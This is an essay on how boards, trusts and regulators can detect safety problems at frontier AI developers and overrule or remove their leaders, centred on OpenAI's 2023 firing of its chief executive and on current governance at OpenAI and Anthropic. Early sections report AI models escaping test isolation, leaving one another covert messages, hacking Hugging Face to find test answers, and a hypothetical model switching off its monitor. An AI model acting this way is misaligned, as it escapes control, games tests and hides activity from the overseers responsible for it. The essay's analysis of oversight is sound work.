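# Intervening in frontier AI companies: detecting safety problems, graduated remedies and changes of leadership

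## What an oversight body needs before it can intervene

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several American states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models had crossed by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations.

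An oversight body is any body with formal authority over a frontier AI developer's leaders or conduct, such as a board, a regulator or a court. It intervenes when it overrides the company's managers on a question of safety, for example by delaying a release, stopping a training run, making managers restore a safeguard or, in the most extreme case, dismissing the chief executive. A body can have a legal power and still be unable to use it effectively. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

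*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. If both assumptions are right, regulators have more reason than developers to stop an unsafe model but know less about it. Company directors face a milder version of this problem, because most of them work part-time and rely on what managers send them.

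### Problems that call for intervention

The most familiar problem is an unsafe release, in which a developer gives the public access to a model that could contribute to serious harm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control.

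Harm can also come before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, on machines that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out through a service for installing software packages, used it to leave one another messages, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The model behind most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an oversight body that watched only releases would have had no occasion to examine it. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar escape at the end of the month, in which its own models hacked three organisations.

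The OpenAI case is also an example of weakened safeguards. The company deliberately ran the test without the protections in its customers' versions, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It also didn't run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software of public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had a good reason to lower the safeguards, which makes this sort of problem hard to police. A board can't sensibly forbid every test with the protections off, so it has to know which tests run that way and what else is containing the model.

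Managers may also mislead the oversight body by telling it something false or leaving out what matters. A body that is misled can't respond properly to other problems either. OpenAI's board made this complaint in 2023 when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. (An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.) A report can also mislead without anyone lying. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed. They had the damage repaired, and the tests resumed.

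### Shareholders, directors and officers

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive and other officers, and the officers run the business. Shareholders can't order the company to delay a model; in general they can only vote for different directors. The board can order almost anything, but it meets only periodically and relies largely on the officers for information about the company. Directors owe the company and its shareholders legal duties that a court can enforce. In young technology companies, a founder may be chief executive, director and large shareholder at once, and so have a vote on the board that supervises the chief executive and a large share of the votes that elect it.

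OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary company can also hold back a dangerous product, since lawsuits and disgrace hurt shareholders, but they have to justify the decision by the shareholders' interests. PBC directors can cite public safety as a reason in its own right. This gives them better legal cover to intervene but puts little more pressure on them to do so. Courts leave directors wide latitude in how they strike the balance, and Delaware lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over it, so members of the public whom an unsafe model might hurt cannot.

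### Who holds authority over a developer

Above, beside and outside the board there are other bodies, and each gets its authority from a different place.

| Oversight body | Where its authority comes from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate board | Company law and the company's charter | The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Controlling nonprofit | The right to choose the company's directors | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company |
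| Trust | A right, written into the company's charter, to choose some directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of seven |
| Regulator | A statute | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Attorney general | The state's power to enforce its laws and supervise charities | California's attorney general, who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 |
| Court | The constitution and statutes, once somebody brings a case | Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over companies incorporated there |

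The bodies inside a company's structure can act on suspicion. A board worried by a test result can delay the model immediately, without proving that anyone broke a law. Regulators, attorneys general and courts need a legal ground and usually much more time, but the company's managers can't remove them. A trust or a nonprofit parent acts mainly indirectly, by choosing the directors who give the orders. OpenAI is an exception, because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which sits within its nonprofit, has explicit authority to halt a release, as Stokel-Walker reports. That authority comes under the memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The attorney general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and states supervise the use of charitable assets.

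None of these bodies covers everything. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control, and takes from governance theory the idea that several partly independent centres, each with its own means of intervening, should watch one another. That description seems right, but the arrangement is not entirely reassuring, because a regulator may hold off on the assumption that the board is dealing with the problem, while the board assumes the same of the regulator.

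Most developers have fewer oversight bodies than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent on that measure, Anthropic 25 percent and the other nine 10 percent or less. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. Anthropic was the only company with a clear additional oversight body outside the board. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit earned no credit as such a body, presumably because the grades cover only what companies wrote in their safety policies. Those policies are weak evidence of what a board would do under pressure.

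The outside bodies draw much of their present authority from three laws. California's SB 53, which National Law Review describes as the first broad state law on advanced AI safety, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers from 1 January 2027. A unit that the state's attorney general created in November 2026 will lead her office's enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

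The American laws mostly produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit. California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), though in September 2026 the governor told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification and kill switches. The EU's AI Office can go further by requiring a company to correct a problem and fining it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

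### The four requirements

An oversight body needs four things besides formal authority before a developer's managers have reason to take it seriously.

An oversight body must learn of a safety problem early enough for intervention to make a difference. This requires detection channels, the routes by which news of a problem reaches the body, such as incident reports, audits, outside evaluations and disclosures by staff. It also requires someone to be looking for problems. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, on 21 July 2026, it said that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the review, but the intrusion had already happened.

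An oversight body needs graduated remedies, a set of responses of increasing severity, so that it can act in proportion to the problem. Evidence about AI safety tends to be weak and ambiguous, such as a few odd test runs or a disagreement between two teams, and a body that can only dismiss a company's leaders will rarely do so on evidence like that. One important remedy is the hold, an order to delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release until stated conditions are met. Frontier companies can carry out holds in practice. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model responsible and paused part of the training of its next models, and in late August its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. It said that this came at significant cost. But OpenAI imposed these measures on itself, which is easier than having an outsider impose them.

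The body must also be able to use its strongest remedy without being undone by the consequences. A board's strongest remedy is to remove the chief executive or directors, and for that it needs a replacement ready to take over, staff who will stay and investors who won't break up the company. A regulator needs a case that will stand up in court and enough political backing to see it through. Milder remedies also depend on this ability, because a chief executive who knows that the board can't safely dismiss him can treat a hold as advice. The ability has drawbacks too, since the board might dismiss someone wrongly, and a chief executive who feels insecure may tell the board less.

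Finally, the body must hear from staff directly. Most channels for detecting problems pass through the managers the body is supposed to supervise, so they are least reliable when those managers are the problem. Staff can also be wrong, see only part of the picture or have a grudge, so what they tell a board is a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem.

An invented example shows how the four requirements depend on one another. A developer called Larkfield plans to release a model in ten days. In 3 of 400 test runs, the model switched off the software monitoring it, and the engineer who found this wants two months to investigate. When all four requirements are in place, the test report reaches the board, a director speaks to the engineer alone, and the board orders a hold. The chief executive is furious but complies because he knows the directors have a successor ready.

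Now suppose that nobody had examined the logs of those 400 runs. Employees can report to the board but have nothing to report, so the board doesn't use its power to order a hold or its plan for a successor. Or suppose the board knows everything but can only dismiss the chief executive. Few directors would do that over three runs in 400, so the model is released on schedule. If instead the board can order a hold but has no successor and no reason to think the staff would stay, the chief executive says that he will resign and take the research team with him, and the directors withdraw the order. And if the engineer has no way to reach the board, the test report goes through the chief executive's office, which changes the description of the three runs to "a minor logging fault, since fixed". The directors could stop the release and withstand a dispute with the chief executive, but nothing in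 the report suggests that they should.

Luck can sometimes make up for something an oversight body lacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to trace the intrusion to its own models. But a body that relies on victims' reports learns of a problem only after someone has been harmed.

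## The firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is the only time an oversight body has removed the chief executive of a leading frontier developer against his will. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial company, and a majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

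Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who also chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, and the remaining six hadn't agreed on replacements. The outside directors had only three of the six votes, so they needed an insider, in practice Sutskever, to join them in doing anything Altman opposed.

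### What the directors knew and how they learned it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner said in 2024 that the directors found out on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied that the underlying model had been out for eight months, that ChatGPT was a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success, according to The Decoder. They may be right about what OpenAI's managers expected, but part of a board's job is to supervise managers' judgement of which releases are minor. It can't do that if it hears only about the releases that managers consider major.

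The complaint about GPT-4 is more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to approve risky changes before they reached users. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman also didn't tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that deployment among the red flags that led to the firing. The error about approvals may have been an honest mistake, and it was Microsoft that ran the India test. Still, the directors relied on Altman for information about the company's main safety check, and twice the information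 he gave them was wrong or incomplete.

The board was also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in other companies. He said that he didn't benefit from it. Toner objected that he had presented himself to the board as a director with no financial interest in the company without mentioning the fund.

In October 2023 two executives came to the board with complaints about Altman. Toner said that executives had used the words "psychological abuse" (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). The two brought evidence, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Toner also said they saw no point in giving Altman feedback because they didn't believe he could or would change. She didn't name the two. Later testimony showed that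 Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had been gathering material against him.

Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman and wrote a 52-page memo about him. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that the outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots, and that he sent them the memo in a disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever didn't send the memo to the full board, because he thought that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear once he knew of them. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

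Concerns about Altman among OpenAI staff predated the firing by years. At a trial in May 2026, Sutskever said that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 drew on memos by several OpenAI staff members, including Dario Amodei, who had left almost three years before the firing and co-founded Anthropic. The magazine called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival and Sutskever founded another AI company, so neither is a disinterested witness today. But both wrote their memos while they worked for Altman, before they had companies of their own to promote.

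### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call around noon the next day, and the board announced its decision within the hour. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director but hoped to keep him as president. He resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed.

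The lack of examples quickly became a problem. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Managers who hadn't made the decision were now explaining it in terms that made it sound trivial. The directors continued to say little. Any specific example would probably have pointed to Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company. Directors who expect a lawsuit also tend to be careful about what they allege in public.

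At a meeting with the directors, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more directly than that. Her answer is a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, which commits the organisation to making advanced AI benefit humanity and doesn't guarantee the organisation's survival. But it was disastrous to say this to managers whose cooperation the board needed. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that those of November 2023 definitely didn't qualify.

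Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back. In a text exchange shown to jurors in the 2026 trial, Altman asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). On Sunday night, after talks about his return had failed, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

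On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 had signed it that morning. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's later account of the crisis. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal four days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted taking part.

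The threat was credible because the letter said that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. The employees could have moved together, with their chief executive, to a firm that already had access to OpenAI's technology, rather than losing their salaries and scattering as staff who quit in protest usually do. Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

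It is hard to say how much the money mattered. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing he wasn't worried about his own equity. Other people surely were, and some may have signed because their colleagues had, or because the board had given them no reason not to. So I wouldn't take the letter as evidence that 90 percent of employees trusted Altman to be candid. It does show that almost nobody at the company was willing to accept the consequences of the board's decision without an explanation.

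Shear promised an investigation and said that, before taking the job, he had checked that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

The directors also came under legal pressure. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that a company lawyer had warned them they would breach their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed. She called this an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023) and argued that the nonprofit's duty was to its mission. The board still had the votes to refuse Altman's return. He and Brockman had lost their seats, so the three outside directors held three of the four votes even after Sutskever changed sides.

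They settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at once, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He regained his seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

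### Competing explanations

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

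According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the reviewers reached that conclusion and had not shared the report inside or outside the company. The findings may still be correct, but the objection is strong because outsiders have only OpenAI's summary, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

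The review and the former directors disagree less than they seem to about why the board fired Altman. Toner said in 2023 that the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. In 2024 she said that the directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as quoted by PYMNTS. In a later interview, SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that the board wasn't getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing. She has consistently described the problem as one of trust. But some of the information that the directors no longer trusted was about safety approvals, so "a breakdown in trust" and "a problem for safety oversight" can describe the same events. The review does rule out the popular story that the board had discovered a dangerous model and fired Altman to stop it.

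A less flattering reading is that the two sides were fighting for control of the board. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and by her account Altman then tried to push her off the board. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that the paper was a pretext and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Altman would have had that majority only if Sutskever voted with him and Brockman. Sutskever might have done so, since he testified that he thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at least once he had supported removing her. If Gwern is right, the outside directors had a reason to act quickly and a personal interest in the outcome. Their motives alone can't settle whether they were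 right, so their evidence against Altman matters more.

Much of the newer evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competing AI business, wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The witnesses included Toner, McCauley and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety policy. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. Her opinion may well be correct, but it has little bearing on whether Altman misled his board in 2023.

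Murati's evidence is more useful. She said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet she had worked to reinstate him, and in June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. A person can believe both that a chief executive is dishonest and that dismissing him this way will wreck the company, so her change of side, and perhaps Sutskever's, is weak evidence that the original complaints were wrong.

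The trial did not settle the matter. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). According to Bloomberg Law, the verdict was only advisory and the dispute was heading to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would mainly have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and would have addressed the firing only indirectly.

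### How the board fell short on the four requirements

The directors learned of problems but had few ways to check what they were told. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. One section of his memo accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending a model called GPT-4 Turbo through the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that committee. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there, but his information was secondhand. The memo also repeated a story about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which had reached Murati through Lightcap. Sutskever hadn't asked Lightcap about it. He said that he had fully believed Murati and had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

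This means that the memo and the executives' complaints, which look like separate pieces of evidence, may have rested largely on one person's account. It doesn't show that the accusations were false. A law firm working for the outside directors could have interviewed Kwon and Lightcap in a week or two. The safety committee's approvals should have been even easier to check. A standing rule that the committee's decisions go straight to the board would have exposed the GPT-4 discrepancy without anyone having to accuse Altman.

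WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a compressed timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The board could have tried milder remedies first, such as demanding written answers, putting him on formal notice or commissioning the outside investigation before the dismissal instead of after it. But the executives had told the directors that giving him feedback was useless, and Toner said that the board expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected anything. A warning would have alerted him to a majority that depended on a single vote, and Sutskever turned out to be easy to win back. Secrecy was therefore probably necessary for the vote to succeed, but it also prevented the directors from testing their evidence or lining up support, which is a large part of why the dismissal failed.

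The board's clearest failure was its lack of preparation. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. They appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision, then replaced her after two days with an outsider whom most of the staff had never met. Between the two appointments, they asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and running both, and he declined. They had not agreed on how to explain their reasons to staff, reached an understanding with Microsoft or planned for the share sale. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. According to 凤凰网科技, Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that she was the one who would decide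 it. Events might have gone differently if the board had secured Murati's support in advance.

Some staff did talk to the directors, which many boards can't expect. But these were a few senior people who feared exposure, and the board had no way to openly use what they said in private. Hundreds of employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and directors who would not tell them what he had done. The two executives who could have told them signed the letter asking for his return.

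## Who can overrule or remove the leaders of each company

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, which was enough to remove him. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules, and Anthropic adopted a new structure when it listed its shares in November 2026. At both companies, the board of the commercial company now decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, and a separate body chooses all or most of that board.

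### OpenAI: the Foundation's shares and the safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, owns about 26 percent of the commercial company, but its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone can appoint the commercial company's directors as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can give up the shares. The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the business or, with some exceptions, to create other stock that votes on directors. Without that last requirement, the company could dilute the Foundation's control by issuing voting stock to new investors.

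OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, including OpenAI's stated beneficiary, all of humanity.

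Both attorneys general obtained a rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is unusual because the directors of other PBCs balance shareholders' interests with others. A director who opposes delaying a model because the delay would reduce revenue is therefore breaking the rule. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director could argue in good faith that losing ground to a less careful rival would harm the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

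The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most direct power over managers. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The SSC can overrule that decision and require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the Foundation and the commercial company also gives the committee an effective right of approval over actions related to safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed.

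The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting a training run or an internal test, which is where the trouble that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began in May 2026. The SSC oversees "model development" as well as deployment, so it has a reasonable claim to intervene before a release. OpenAI would do better to settle this in writing than to leave the committee to argue it with managers during an emergency.

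Kolter cannot sit on the commercial company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety and security. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2023 board, which learned about safety approvals mainly from the chief executive. But the committee still depends on what managers choose to send the directors, and its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grantmaking.

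### The same people on both boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the commercial board. This overlap undermines the Foundation's main power, which is to remove members of the commercial board. If that board approved a reckless release, its own members would make up almost the entire group deciding whether to remove anyone for it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

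Some overlap between the two boards is useful, because a nonprofit board made up only of outsiders would know less about the business, and the 2023 directors were badly hampered by knowing too little. The attorneys general evidently accepted this, since they required only that a second director join Kolter in serving solely on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each.

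The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the second position in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and was an early trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who aren't on the commercial board. California's wording is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. The attorney general seems very unlikely to object to Christiano on that ground.

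Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of the commercial board to be independent, but it lets that board judge whether directors' outside interests compromise their independence.

The memorandum also gives California's attorney general regular access. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the commercial company every quarter. The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the commercial company's mission, a material weakening of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review major transactions on that list at the Foundation's expense.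 The notice gives him time to object in court but no veto. The notice requirement doesn't cover the release of a dangerous model or the dismissal of a chief executive, so he might learn of a crisis like that of 2023 from the news. A separate clause entitles him to advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority but doesn't specify how far in advance.

### Counting votes at OpenAI

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Neither attorney general's published terms include the new rule. The account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's side wanted to show that the nonprofit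 had lost control, so Schizer's interpretation of the change deserves some caution. The threshold is a matter of fact, and OpenAI's lawyers could have corrected it in court.

Suppose the commercial board consists of Sam Altman and eight directors who aren't employees. Two-thirds of eight is 5.33, so six of them must vote to dismiss him, and any three can block the dismissal. If there were nine such directors, it would still take six votes to dismiss him, and four could block it.

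The two-thirds requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the rule excludes employees from the count. In 2023, the three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. Under the newer rule, two of them could have done it without him. Altman is better protected today because there are more outside directors, and two-thirds of them would have to agree.

The Foundation may offer another route. If its board consists of the same nine people plus Kolter and Christiano, and can remove commercial directors by a simple majority, six of its eleven members would be enough. Four of the eight outside directors could join Kolter and Christiano to remove the other four from the commercial board. The four remaining non-employee directors could then dismiss Altman if all of them voted to do so. Both routes take six people, but the second needs only four of the outside directors who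 sit on both boards, because the two Foundation-only directors supply the other votes.

Removing half the board to win a vote, however, would almost certainly lead to lawsuits. The four remaining directors would face a hostile staff and would have to explain why they had removed colleagues merely for disagreeing. The Foundation's power to remove directors is more useful as a threat, or for replacing directors gradually, than for dismissing a chief executive quickly.

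### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers received Class A stock, which carries one vote per share but gives them little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, assigns most of the power to two special shares, which carry no right to profits.

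The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the board's seven directors. Founder LLC, which Anthropic's seven co-founders own, holds the Class F share. This carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute the 50.1 percent.

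The trust's position has grown stronger since its creation in 2023. At first it elected one of five directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust would gain the right to elect more as the company reached time and fundraising milestones. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health, not AI safety.

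### Why the trust can't dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's trust is legally a shareholder, though an unusual one, so it can choose directors but can't dismiss officers. Popular AI reports that the company's prospectus expressly states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic had taken the same position just after the OpenAI crisis. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even once it elected most of the board.

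Trustees who had lost confidence in Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would begin by asking the directors they had elected to dismiss him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people more likely to agree. The trustees couldn't order the new directors to dismiss him, because directors owe their duties to the company and must form their own judgement. The founders elect the other three directors, so they could keep Amodei on the board after he had lost his job.

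This indirectness makes a hasty dismissal less likely, because at least two groups have to be persuaded and the directors who finally vote must defend the decision as good for Anthropic. It also makes the trust slow to act. If trustees learned on a Monday that the company would release a dangerous model that Friday, they would have to rely on the directors already in office.

### Counting votes at Anthropic

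On a full board of seven, four directors must agree to dismiss Amodei. The four elected by the trust can do it without the other three, but only if all four agree. If the trustees must first replace reluctant directors, and they decide by simple majority, three of the five trustees must also agree, which raises the minimum to seven people.

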